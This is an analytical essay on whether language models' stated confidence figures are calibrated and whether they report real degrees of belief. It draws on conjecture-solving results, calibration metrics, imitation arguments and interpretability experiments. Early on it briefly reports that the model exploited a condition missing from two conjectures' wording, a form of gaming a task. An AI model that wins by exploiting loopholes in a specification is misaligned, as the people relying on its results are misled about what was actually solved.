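Every question in these tests has a known answer, which may have been in the text a model learned from. Testing a model on open problems in mathematics avoids this, because nobody yet knows the answers. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and to state a probability for each. The conjectures were in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. The model then worked on them until 1 September, searching the literature, running computations and using several copies of itself in parallel. The researchers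 counted a solution only if it was formalised in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

Thirteen of the conjectures were left out because eight had already been solved, three were not clear true-or-false questions, and in two the model had exploited a condition missing from the wording. The model solved 9 of the other 87.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
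| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The stated probabilities averaged 62%, but the model solved 10% of the conjectures. The expected calibration error was 0.51, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by writing "50%" every time. But the AUROC was 0.71, so the model tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it solved. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician who could run the model on only a few of the problems would therefore have a better chance of success by starting with those 17.

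However, the AUROC of 0.71 is based on only nine successes, and a standard approximation gives a range of about 0.52 to 0.91. The true uncertainty is greater because some of the successes were not independent, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three.

The request may have caused some of the overconfidence. If the model had judged that it had an even chance with only ten conjectures, it could have listed 100 only by inflating its figures for the other 90. Nearly half of its figures were in the lowest band the instructions allowed, as one would expect if it did this. But such inflation would not explain why the model solved only 6 of the 25 conjectures to which it gave between 70% and 89%. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model often reduced a problem to a simpler one and treated this as most of a proof.

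The model was also predicting its own success, rather than an outside event such as an election or a share price, so it had to estimate its own ability as well as the difficulty of each problem. It may have estimated quite well which conjectures were easier but greatly overestimated its own ability on all of them, which would produce the pattern in the table.

### The same model on different questions

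GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in the same family, had an average confidence much closer to its accuracy on another task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested whether models can tell AI-generated portraits from real ones. Most of the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick, the most overconfident, had an average confidence of 87.5% and an accuracy of 58.3%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy.

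An average gap of zero can hide errors in opposite directions, such as when a model is 20 points overconfident about half the portraits and 20 points underconfident about the other half. So it also helps to know how much more confident a model was when it was right than when it was wrong. This difference was close to zero for most of the June models and reached 12.4 points for the July models, which is better but still modest.

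*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models that answer questions as agents, carrying out several steps on their own. The models routinely stated confidence between 90% and 100% but were right much less often than that. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in that range, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its figures more widely.

GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on average about portraits, but its Ultra version was off by 51 points about conjectures. It therefore makes little sense to call a model well calibrated without naming the subject.

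A model's stated confidence can also change while it works on a single question. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), an open Qwen model with 122 billion parameters searched the web for answers that are hard to find, and stated its confidence at each step. Halfway through, it was 77% confident on average, but it succeeded only 31% of the time. By the end, its average confidence had fallen to 65%, which was closer to the success rate but still more than twice as high. The ECE at the end was 0.34, the same as the difference between average confidence and the success rate. These are equal only if the model was overconfident or exactly right at every level of confidence.

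The programme writer's question about *The Bartered Bride* is most like the trivia questions on which chat models were already well calibrated in 2023. If she asked how sure the model was that a proof would work, she should expect a figure that is much too high. A question about an obscure opera would fall somewhere between the two, and nobody can tell from these tests how far off the figure would be.

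### Why calibration does not settle the matter

It is tempting to read the good results as signs that models report what they believe, and the bad ones as signs that they don't. But calibration compares a statement with the world, while a report connects a statement with a belief. Suppose a speaker has a degree of belief $c$, states a probability $q$, and is right in a share $a$ of such cases. Then

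$$q - a = (q - c) + (c - a).$$

The first term on the right is the error in the report and the second is the error in the belief, but calibration measures only their sum.

Suppose two colleagues each have a degree of belief of 0.9 in what they say about composers, and each is right 60% of the time. The first says "90%", so he is overconfident by 30 points but reports his degree of belief exactly. The second has learned from experience to say "60%" whatever he thinks, so he is perfectly calibrated but understates his degree of belief by 30 points. The second colleague is more useful to the programme writer when she is deciding whether to check a name, but only the first tells her what he believes.

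So a stated probability can report a model's degree of belief without being calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra stated probabilities between 80% and 89% for eight conjectures and solved three. That success rate doesn't show whether the model faithfully reported a degree of belief that was too high or had a lower degree of belief and wrote a higher figure because the request called for one.

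A well-calibrated system may also have no degrees of belief. A program that prints "70%" beside every answer is perfectly calibrated if 70% of its answers are right, though its AUROC is only 0.5 because a constant number can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Discrimination is harder to get without a graded state. If the AUROC is well above 0.5, and not by luck, whatever produces the stated probabilities must vary with whether the answers are right. But it could have little to do with the model's attitude to its answer. Xia and colleagues' simulated estimator ignored the answers, yet it had a higher AUROC than GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had on the conjectures.

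A researcher could test for this by giving a second model of similar ability each question, but not the first model's answer, and having it estimate how likely the first model is to be right. If the first model's stated probabilities predict its success no better than the second model's estimates do, they may reflect only how hard the questions look. If they predict it clearly better, they must depend on something the second model wasn't given, perhaps how well the first model remembers the page of *Harry Potter*, or just which answer it gave. To rule out the second possibility, the researcher could give the second model the answer as well.

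Poor discrimination seems to be stronger evidence than poor calibration that stated probabilities don't report degrees of belief. Many people are overconfident, and nobody concludes that they have no degrees of belief. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated probabilities had hardly any connection with whether its answers were right. Either its degrees of belief had hardly any connection with the truth, or its stated probabilities had hardly any connection with its degrees of belief. Flash-Lite answered 55% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%, so it clearly had some relevant information. That makes the second explanation somewhat more likely, but not certain, because a student who had memorized half the answers and couldn't tell which half would show the same pattern.

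### What good scores on both do support

If a model's stated probabilities had both good calibration and good discrimination, they would help the programme writer decide which names to check. She could check a name given 60% and leave one given 95%.

Such a result supports two of the four conditions for counting the figures as reports. First, the figure probably depends on something graded that varies with how good the model's answer is. Second, people who read "90%" as "right nine times in ten" will not be misled, so the figures fit how readers use them, which is the main purpose of the shared convention. The result doesn't show that the graded quantity is an attitude to the proposition, or that it affects anything apart from the number. Nearly all these tests end when the model writes its figure, so they can't show whether the same state guides its behaviour.

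The strength of this evidence also depends on the range of questions. A model that has learned which figures go with which kinds of trivia could stay calibrated on more trivia. It would have much more trouble with portraits, proofs and web searches, where the usual success rates are different and people write with different habits of confidence. If one model's figures matched its success rate across all of these, and separated right answers from wrong ones within each, that would be hard to explain unless the figures drew on some general measure of how likely it was to be right. GPT-5.6 Sol's results fall far short of that combination of calibration across tasks and discrimination within them.

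## Could a model trained on human text be repeating how people express confidence?

When a person writes "90% sure" on a forum, she is reporting how confident she is. A language model in its first stage of training has to predict that figure from the text before it, and it can do this well by learning how often people write "90%" in similar contexts. The task doesn't require the model to report its own confidence. So when it writes "90%" after naming Smetana, it may only be predicting what a person would have written there, in which case the programme writer learns nothing about the model from the figure.

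Ordinary questions hide this problem, because what is easy for people is often easy for models too. An invented case separates the two. Suppose collectors on a small forum discuss who sang the lead in provincial performances of *The Bartered Bride*. They own the printed programmes, so they are nearly always right, and they know it. Of those who give a figure, 70% write "95% sure", 20% write "90%" and 10% write "80%". A model has learned the tone of these discussions, but each singer's name came up too rarely for it to learn who sang where. Asked about one performance, it picks one of the company's five sopranos. If it imitates the forum perfectly, its average figure is

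$$0.7 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 90 + 0.1 \times 80 = 92.5,$$

but it is right one time in five. The collectors were well calibrated, and a faithful copy of them is overconfident by 72.5 points.

Imitating people can also make a model state too low a probability. Most people asked to name the weekday of an opera's premiere without a calendar will say they are guessing. A model that can work out the weekday would be right nearly every time, but it would state a low probability if it imitated them.

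On the pure imitation view, the probability or odds a model states depend only on what people tend to write after similar text. If the model had been less sure of its answer but the preceding text, including the question and answer, had been the same, then on this view it would have stated the same figure. The objection therefore challenges the second of the four conditions for a report, that the statement depends on the model's graded state. It does not settle whether the model has such a state.

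Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) object in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that training teaches a model people's ways of sounding sure or unsure, "not how often they are right when they do". Theirs is a position paper that doesn't test this claim, and their company builds a rival kind of model. The claim is also too strong as a description of the training text. People post forecasts and later post the results, and they answer quiz questions and get corrected, so a good predictor of text could learn a fair amount about how often confident people are right. But this would still be information about people. In the example, the model could know exactly how reliable the collectors are without knowing any more about its own chance of naming the right soprano.

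Keeling and Street make the more careful argument that a model's statements of confidence may have a debunking explanation, one that accounts for the statements without assuming that the model has degrees of belief. For example, suppose a company plays callers a recording at all hours saying that its lines are unusually busy. A caller who knows this can't tell from the recording whether the lines are busy or free. Similarly, if imitation fully explains a model's "90%", the figure is not evidence for or against a degree of belief. Keeling and Street do not claim that imitation does fully explain it. They leave open that models' reports could be evidence under the right circumstances, and say that nobody yet understands well what those circumstances are.

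### Human habits in the figures

The confidence figures that models give resemble people's in some ways. In 2023, Miao Xiong and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as percentages, and most of the answers were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating how people talk about confidence.

According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), speakers use round numbers when they don't know the exact value or don't need it, and listeners take them as approximate. Saying "50" for 52 hardly misleads anyone, but saying "52" for 50 suggests precision the speaker doesn't have. Large collections of text reflect this habit of rounding. The paper cites work showing that a few numbers dominate The Pile, a training corpus, and that small and round numbers are especially common in the British National Corpus.

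They also counted percentages in several kinds of text. 100 was extremely common in newspapers, where people often declare themselves completely certain, and 50 was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. They then checked whether the percentages and phrases common in such texts are also common in models' answers. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau ranged from 0.33 to 0.53 for phrases such as "probably" and "certainly", and from 0.06 to 0.47 for percentages.

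So models tend to favour the phrases that people favour and, less certainly, the same numbers. Ulmer and colleagues note that they can't tell whether the models were trained on these particular texts. A bigger problem with using the result to support the imitation objection is that a person who reports her degrees of belief honestly also rounds to fives and uses "probably" more than "conceivably". We can learn from these habits where a model got its vocabulary, but not what makes it write 90 on one occasion and 60 on another.

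In "Navigating the Grey Area" (2023), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues added phrases such as "I'm sure it's", "I think it's" and "Wikipedia says it's" to questions. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that accuracy varied by more than 80% depending on the phrase, and that expressions of high certainty lowered it. This is odd if a model treats "I'm sure" as a sign that someone knows the answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a training corpus, where expressions of certainty on question-and-answer sites were associated with questions and hedges with answers. A model that imitates text from such sites might therefore give a worse answer after "I'm sure". However, the experiment tested how confident words affect answers, so a model's own confidence could still affect which words it writes.

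In other respects, models don't imitate people very well. People tend to be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o for this pattern and found that the models' confidence was less sensitive to difficulty than people's. When they asked for the confidence first and the answer in a separate prompt, the models were less overconfident, and their stated confidence varied with difficulty more like people's. A model that simply repeated what people write should have shown the human pattern without this change in procedure.

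*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. It compared the confidence a model would have stated just before and just after each expression of doubt in its written reasoning. The two values were within 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for Qwen3-VL, an open model, and in 49% for a version trained for calibration. Neither model showed a systematic drop in confidence after expressing doubt. In one case, the model expressed doubt six times, corrected itself repeatedly, gave a wrong answer and rated its confidence at 9 out of 10.

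A model that hesitates need not end up less confident, since a second look may settle the doubt. But over many cases, we would expect hesitation to lower the ratings somewhat if they tracked the model's confidence. We would also expect a drop if the model were imitating people, because a person who has just changed her mind six times doesn't usually write "9 out of 10". The result fits neither view well. It suggests a simpler habit of giving a high rating whenever asked for one, whatever came before.

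### People learn the words from others too

One reply is that everyone learns to express confidence by imitation. A child hears "I'm sure" and "I think so" from her parents long before she can explain the difference. If people couldn't use phrases they learned from others to report their beliefs, nobody would report beliefs, and no shared convention for doing so could start.

The reply is right that the origin of a phrase doesn't settle what it depends on now. But the child gets correction as well as examples. When she says "I'm sure it's in the drawer" and it isn't, someone remarks on it. After enough of this, her "sure" comes to depend on her own state. A model gets no such correction in the first stage of training. It must predict a figure someone else wrote, so if a collector wrote "95% sure", 95 is the right prediction even if the model knows little about sopranos.

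Even so, a model might learn to use its own confidence to predict how confident other people will sound. Suppose it has to predict whether a stranger will write "definitely" or "maybe" after naming a composer. If the answer appeared thousands of times in the training text, most people who give it are probably sure of it, and the model can probably produce it easily. An internal signal of how easily it can produce the answer would therefore help it predict the stranger's wording. The model would still be imitating people, but its figures would meet the second condition on ordinary questions. They would mislead in cases like the forum, where people write confidently about facts the model never learned.

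A model could learn from people how to express confidence and still use those expressions to report its own degrees of belief, so evidence that it learned its figures from people doesn't show that they aren't reports. Research on what happens inside models can test whether their stated confidence draws on an internal signal, and there is some evidence that it does. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* concludes that stated confidence draws on an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

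Human confidence, too, is partly inferred, not just read from a private state. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how people judge their own accuracy and describes confidence as an inference from clues. One of the most important clues is the memory of how similar tasks turned out. For example, a student who has never got a certain kind of exercise wrong trusts her latest answer without rechecking it. Someone who had watched her do the earlier exercises could reach the same verdict. We still take her "I'm sure" as a report of her degree of belief, because she made the inference herself and acts on its result.

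Zhang and colleagues give models the feedback on their own accuracy that Vandeventer and colleagues think is missing. Their program records a model's past tasks, the confidence it stated for each and whether it succeeded. For a new task, the program finds the 50 past tasks most alike in content and stated confidence, and calculates the share that succeeded. It shows the model these results, asks for a revised figure, and averages that figure with the share. A model that stated 90% on similar tasks but got only 60% of them right would be shown this before revising its figure. In 23 of 24 comparisons across four models, the resulting estimates separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as agreement among ten samples did. The improvement also shows that a model's first figure reflects little of its past results.

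A pretrained model continues text by anybody, but post-training makes it write mostly as an assistant, and no human has the assistant's particular mixture of knowledge and ignorance. Some post-training compares the assistant's answers with the right ones. The model's own errors then start to matter, and stating a probability that ignores them could reduce its reward. This gives the model the kind of correction that the child got, which it didn't get from predicting text.

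The correction may not work on confidence. Most rewards concern the answer, and those that depend on human approval can encourage the wrong behavior. Ulmer and colleagues cite research on reward models, which are programs trained to predict which answers people will prefer. These models gave higher scores to plain statements than to emphatic ones, and negative scores to hedged ones. Such training gives a language model its own way of speaking, but also teaches it not to sound unsure.

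### Separating imitation from report

A researcher could test whether a model is repeating human expressions of confidence by using questions that are equally hard for people. Suppose there are 200 such questions, about 60% of people get each one right, and they state 70% confidence on average. The model answers 120 correctly and 80 incorrectly. If it only repeats what people write about such questions, its stated probabilities should be about the same for both groups. If those probabilities depend on the model's own chance of being right, they should be higher for the 120 it answered correctly.

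The researcher would also have to compare right and wrong answers that people find equally plausible. Otherwise, a model that wrongly names Mozart as the composer of a Czech comic opera might state a low figure just because people express doubt around implausible answers. If the model's figures were no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, that wouldn't prove imitation, because the model could believe its wrong answers as firmly as its right ones.

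The closest published experiments measure difficulty by how other models perform. Some test whether a model can predict its own success better than another model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) ran this comparison on five families of models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, with and without showing the predictor the answer. Models had no consistent advantage in predicting their own success, whether or not the predictors had special training for the task.

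*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found the same with a different kind of self-report. Models wrote a sentence and then judged whether the sampling temperature had been high or low. A model was no better at judging its own temperature than another model was at judging it from the sentence, and neither beat chance. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), describing this line of work, notes that a model asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reports a high temperature whatever the real setting. The model words its answer as a report about itself but infers it from the style of the text.

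Such comparisons may miss private information when two models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. Each model's internal state can then be used to predict the other's success, so equal performance doesn't show that neither has private information. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that the models they tested were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. They trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity at the end of a question to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. On the full sets of questions, classifiers that used another model's activity mostly did as well as those that used the model's own.

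They then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activity was the better guide by about 5% in every combination they tried. In mathematics it had no advantage. They suggest that the difference comes from memory, because a model's ability to recall a particular fact depends on its own training, while the difficulty of a calculation is much the same across models.

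This matters for the programme writer, whose question is about a fact. A model seems to have some information that another model lacks about how well it knows facts. But the advantage is small, and the main experiments used models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters. The classifiers also used the models' internal activity, so a model could contain this information and still write "90%" without using it.

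Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, ran the mirror image of the test. They kept only the problems that a model had solved, and asked whether signs of uncertainty still rose with difficulty, which they measured as the share of other models that failed. On two sets of mathematics problems, the correlations averaged

| Sign of uncertainty | Correlation with difficulty, solved problems only |
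|---|---|
| Length of the solution | 0.54 |
| Change of answer when the problem is reworded | 0.49 |
| Variety of answers over repeated samples | 0.44 |
| Average spread of token probabilities | 0.14 |

A single right answer is a poor measure of how well a model can solve a problem, so it is weak evidence that most of these signs describe the problem more than the model's own success. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-8B chose the right option, E, for a problem that most of the other models failed. Given seven rewordings, it chose E twice and A three times, and gave no usable answer twice. Its first answer had been lucky, and the changes of answer reflected its own weak grasp as well as the problem's difficulty. A good test of imitation should therefore compare a model's stated figures with how often it solves a problem over many attempts.

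Zhang and colleagues found that a record of another model's past successes usually worked almost as well for estimating a model's chance of success as the model's own record, but it failed where the two models' errors differed. This suggests that most of the information about a model's chance of success is common to many models, and that the part specific to one model shows up only in a minority of cases, so average scores are almost useless for detecting it.

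How hard a question is for other models is only a rough guide to how hard it is for people. Bao and colleagues found correlations between the two of 0.35 on one set of problems and 0.54 on the other. Questions that are equally hard for a group of models may therefore vary a great deal in how hard people find them, and hence in how confidently people write about them. The experiments above make it likely that stated figures rest largely on public clues, but they don't show how much of that is due to how people talk.

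### Whose confidence is it?

If a model imitates how people express confidence, the confidence it states may depend on whom it is imitating. Xu and colleagues told three models to answer as an expert, a layperson, or someone of a particular race, gender or age. The models' stated confidence changed in line with stereotypes, while the accuracy of their answers stayed the same.

Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same 250 trivia questions in different imagined situations. The models played, for example, an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. In a neutral setting, most of the models expressed confidence in words, in numbers, or not at all. When they played a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed confidence, often in both words and numbers. How well the words and numbers matched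 the models' accuracy also changed drastically between situations.

These results are among the clearest signs of imitation, because the stated confidence changed with the kind of person the model was imitating while the knowledge behind its answers stayed the same. But the model had been told to play a part. An actor who knows the capital of Australia can play a man who is unsure of it, and we can't tell from his hesitant line whether he has beliefs of his own. We still need to know whether the model is also playing a part when it answers as the ordinary assistant, without being asked to play one.

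Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argue in "Role play with large language models" (2023) that a chatbot plays a character suggested by its training and the conversation so far, and that it doesn't settle on one character from the start. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. An honest player thinks of an object and keeps to it, but a model need not have any object in mind. It gives answers consistent with its previous ones, and if someone asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well.

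They also discuss a model that was trained before a football World Cup and afterwards still names the previous winners as champions. On their account, the model is playing the part of a person who is mistaken in good faith, using the information it has, and doesn't literally believe what it writes.

This view suggests that the "90%" given for the opera question is what a helpful and knowledgeable assistant would write, and that any degree of belief is the character's. As in the twenty questions case, the model might have given a different figure if asked again, one that suited the character equally well, with no internal state behind either figure.

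However, a model playing a character still draws on its own information. The assistant's answer about Smetana can only be as good as the information in the model. If the character's figures also rose and fell with the quality of that information, across many questions and repeated conversations, they would depend on a graded state of the model, even though the manner of speaking belonged to a role. The example from Shanahan and colleagues is consistent with this, since the model names the old champions because of what it has learned. The second condition could therefore still be met under the role-play view, but a researcher should check whether the figures stay the same when the role changes. The figures that Xu and colleagues collected changed with the role.

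Shanahan argues separately, in "Talking about Large Language Models" (2022), that to believe something in the full sense, a system must be able to check its beliefs against the world and revise them. He holds that a bare model, which only continues text, can't do this. If we ask it who first walked on the Moon, he writes, we are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the distribution of words in a huge body of text. We might say casually that the model knows the answer, as we say that an encyclopedia does. He allows that the case changes as developers connect models to things such as search tools and cameras. His requirement is close to the fourth condition, that the state behind the figure also guides what the model does. A model that looks up composers when it is unsure and corrects itself has more of what Shanahan requires than one that only answers.

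### Does "90%" mean anything when a model writes it?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) take the more radical position that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that models have no such intentions.

The first step of the argument uses ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat. Her listeners can see this and naturally think she has said something true, but most of us would agree that what she said was false, because she meant the animal. The argument then extends this point to all language. Any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages, and a speaker has to be using a particular one. This doesn't require a conscious decision. It is enough that she says the words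 because she thinks a certain kind of bat is in the window.

When GPT-4 Turbo gave odds below 1 on its own answers, it was unclear whether these were odds against the answers, as a bookmaker would quote, or odds in favour. If Hattangadi and Schoubye are right, neither reading is correct, because the model had no intention that could make one correct.

The second step is less convincing. They argue that a model can't have the required states because it processes tokens that needn't be words, because it encodes "bat" by the same list of numbers whichever bat is meant, and because it only ever learns to predict tokens. The claim about "bat" is true only of the network's first layer. As Keeling and Street explain, each later layer recalculates a token's numbers using the tokens around it, so "bat" next to "cricket" gets different numbers from "bat" next to "cave". The argument from training would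 also imply that people can't have beliefs about anything except reproduction. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, and it produced people with beliefs about many other things.

Other philosophers reply that a model's words can get their meanings from the people whose text it learned from. Hattangadi and Schoubye discuss a version of this reply by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. In the example, a student named Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it to her teacher. Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, but her claim is still about Peano because she picked up the name from a community that uses it for him. On this view, models have picked up their words from the same community.

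Hattangadi and Schoubye answer with a remark by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. To borrow a word's meaning, a speaker has to intend to use the word as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention must be so slight that a model might have it. Neither side has a decisive argument, and it is hard to see what would count as one without a better account of slight intentions.

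Even if models can borrow the meaning of their words from human speakers, that doesn't answer the imitation objection. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to photocopiers, whose copies mean what the originals mean although the machine intends nothing. If a colleague writes "I am 90% sure" and someone photocopies the note, the copy is meaningful, but the confidence it expresses is the colleague's. The photocopier's "90%" therefore meets the third condition, because readers understand the words as the community does, but fails the second.

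Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that models' outputs are meaningless, but they accept that people learn true things from them. Readers supply a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced the words, as a walker might read a sentence into an ant's trail, and this pretence is often useful. The programme writer could treat "90%" as she treats the height of the mercury in a thermometer, which depends on the temperature even though the mercury has no intentions. If Hattangadi and Schoubye's argument is sound, a model can't be a party to a convention in David Lewis's sense, but experiments would still be needed to find out whether its figures depend on a graded state.

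### Imitating people on purpose

Ulmer and colleagues think models should imitate human expressions of uncertainty more closely. They argue that users treat chatbots as people whatever developers do, so a chatbot should express confidence in a way they understand. They say they don't want to make models seem more human than they already do.

Their first demand is that a model use "likely" for about the same degree of confidence in every conversation, as most individuals do. They also want models to explain what makes them unsure, to choose sensibly between words and numbers, and to adapt to the user. They surveyed 53 papers on stated uncertainty, of which 61% dealt with numbers and only 19% with hedges worked naturally into an answer.

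This would help with the third condition, which a model can only meet by using words as people do. But people also adjust their expressed confidence for reasons unrelated to the facts. Ulmer and colleagues themselves list several, noting that speakers hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and exaggerate to persuade. A model that copied these habits would sound more like a person, but its stated confidence would be less informative, as the example of the citizen addressing the monarch suggests. So developers would have to teach a model what people mean by their expressions of confidence without also teaching it to hedge out of politeness or exaggerate to persuade.

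Adapting to the user carries a similar risk. Suppose one reader can tolerate a mistake and another can't. If the model writes "90%" to the first and "70%" to the second about the same answer, it isn't reporting how sure it is in either case. It would do better to give both readers the same figure and advise only the second to check the answer.

They don't settle whether a chatbot should round its figures. An unrounded "87%" suggests that the model can distinguish 87% from 85%, which would be misleading unless its repeated answers were that stable. "About 90%" implies less precision, and people already know how to interpret it.

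## What inside the model produces the stated probability?

With an open model, whose parameters are published, a researcher can keep the question about *The Bartered Bride* and the answer "Smetana" the same, try to weaken whatever inside the model goes with being sure, and see whether the model still writes "90%". This tests the second condition for a report, that the statement depends on the graded state, more directly than comparing stated figures with right answers.

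### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called the token's activations, and passes them to the next layer. Through a mechanism called attention, a token's activations can depend on those of earlier tokens, but not later ones.

A probe is a small statistical model that a researcher trains to predict something from the activations, such as whether the answer is right. Steering means adding a chosen pattern of numbers to the activations while the language model runs and seeing how its output changes. Patching means copying activations from one run into another.

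A probe can find information that the model never uses. Steering and patching give better evidence than probing that a state affects what the model writes.

### Confidence that forms before anyone asks for it

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, researchers at Google DeepMind compare two hypotheses. One is that the model computes its confidence only when asked, by going back to the question and the answer. The other is that it computes its confidence while producing the answer, stores it, and retrieves it when asked.

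The main experiments tested Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, on trivia questions. Each prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer with phrases such as "Almost certain", and a colon, after which the model wrote its rating. The line break comes before the instructions, so the activations there can't reflect the request for a rating. If they still control the rating, the model must have formed something like confidence before it read the request.

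The researchers first computed the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence trials. Adding this difference at the line break raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. This steering had the strongest effect at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

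Next they replaced the activations at the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, so that the model could no longer assess its answer, and the ratings fell to the lowest class. Then they restored the original activations at the line break alone, one layer at a time. This brought back part of the confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25. Restoring the colon's activations in the late layers brought back nearly all of it. This is unsurprising because the model computes the rating directly from those activations.

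The line break might just hold a summary of the answer, which the model evaluates later. To test this, the researchers copied the line break's activations from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence trial about a different question, and the rating fell. The reverse swap raised it, and swaps between trials with similar confidence had no such effect. The swaps alone don't rule out a summary, because a summary of an easy question and its answer might also have raised the rating. But steering added the same pattern for every question, and a summary of one particular answer couldn't explain why that worked.

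Finally, they blocked attention between chosen tokens. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking attention to an irrelevant token did. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, at earlier layers. So the information seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

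But with the longer prompt, blocking the link between the colon and the line break changed nothing, perhaps because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens between them. Even with the short prompt, nearly four in five ratings stayed the same. The researchers call storage and retrieval the dominant pathway, though not the only one. "Dominant" may be a little strong, but a state that forms with the answer clearly has some influence on the rating.

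The researchers found much the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. In Magistral, disrupting the line break alone had little effect, because information about confidence was also spread over the written reasoning. The researchers disclose that they work for the company that develops Gemma, but the results from two other companies' models make this conflict of interest less of a concern.

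They also tested whether the stored state is just the answer's token probability, and the results show that the stated confidence is not a copy of that probability. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Interventions at the token just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first token, had no effect on the rating.

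The researchers think the stated probability reflects an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. They may be right, but the gap between 10% and 38% is weak evidence for this, because the activations also contain information about the topic and the wording of the answer. If Gemma rated all its answers about opera a little lower, whether or not they were right, a probe could use the topic to help predict the ratings.

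These experiments rule out the crudest version of the imitation objection, in which a model that has just named a composer writes whatever number usually comes next, regardless of how it arrived at the name. They don't rule out a subtler version, in which the model uses an internal signal to predict how sure a human writer would sound. The stored state could be such a signal. To find out what it represents, we need to know what else it correlates with.

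### Standing by an answer and being right

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind compares how well stated confidence predicts whether a model's answer is correct and whether the model commits to it. He had each model answer a multiple-choice question and rate its confidence in a separate step. Later he showed the model its answer and had it choose whether a fictitious user would see that answer (committing) or "I don't know" (abstaining). The earlier prompts didn't mention this choice.

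He tested GPT-4o, Qwen 3 235B and Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B on two sets of questions each. When the models used labelled classes, their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65. In all eight combinations of model and question set, the ratings were better at separating the answers the model later committed to from those it withheld, with AUROCs 0.05 to 0.26 higher. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, and overall predicted commitment about as well as the ratings.

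By itself, this difference doesn't count against the ratings, since a perfectly honest and calibrated model could produce it too. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, is 90% sure of half of them and 50% sure of the other half, and is right exactly that often. It commits to an answer when it is at least 60% sure. Its confidence then predicts its commitments perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But 25 of its 70 right answers have the low figure and 5 of its 30 wrong answers have the high one, so the AUROC for correctness is

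$$\frac{45 \times 25 + \tfrac{1}{2}(45 \times 5 + 25 \times 25)}{70 \times 30} \approx 0.74.$$

The difference is 0.26, as large as any that Kumaran found with labelled classes.

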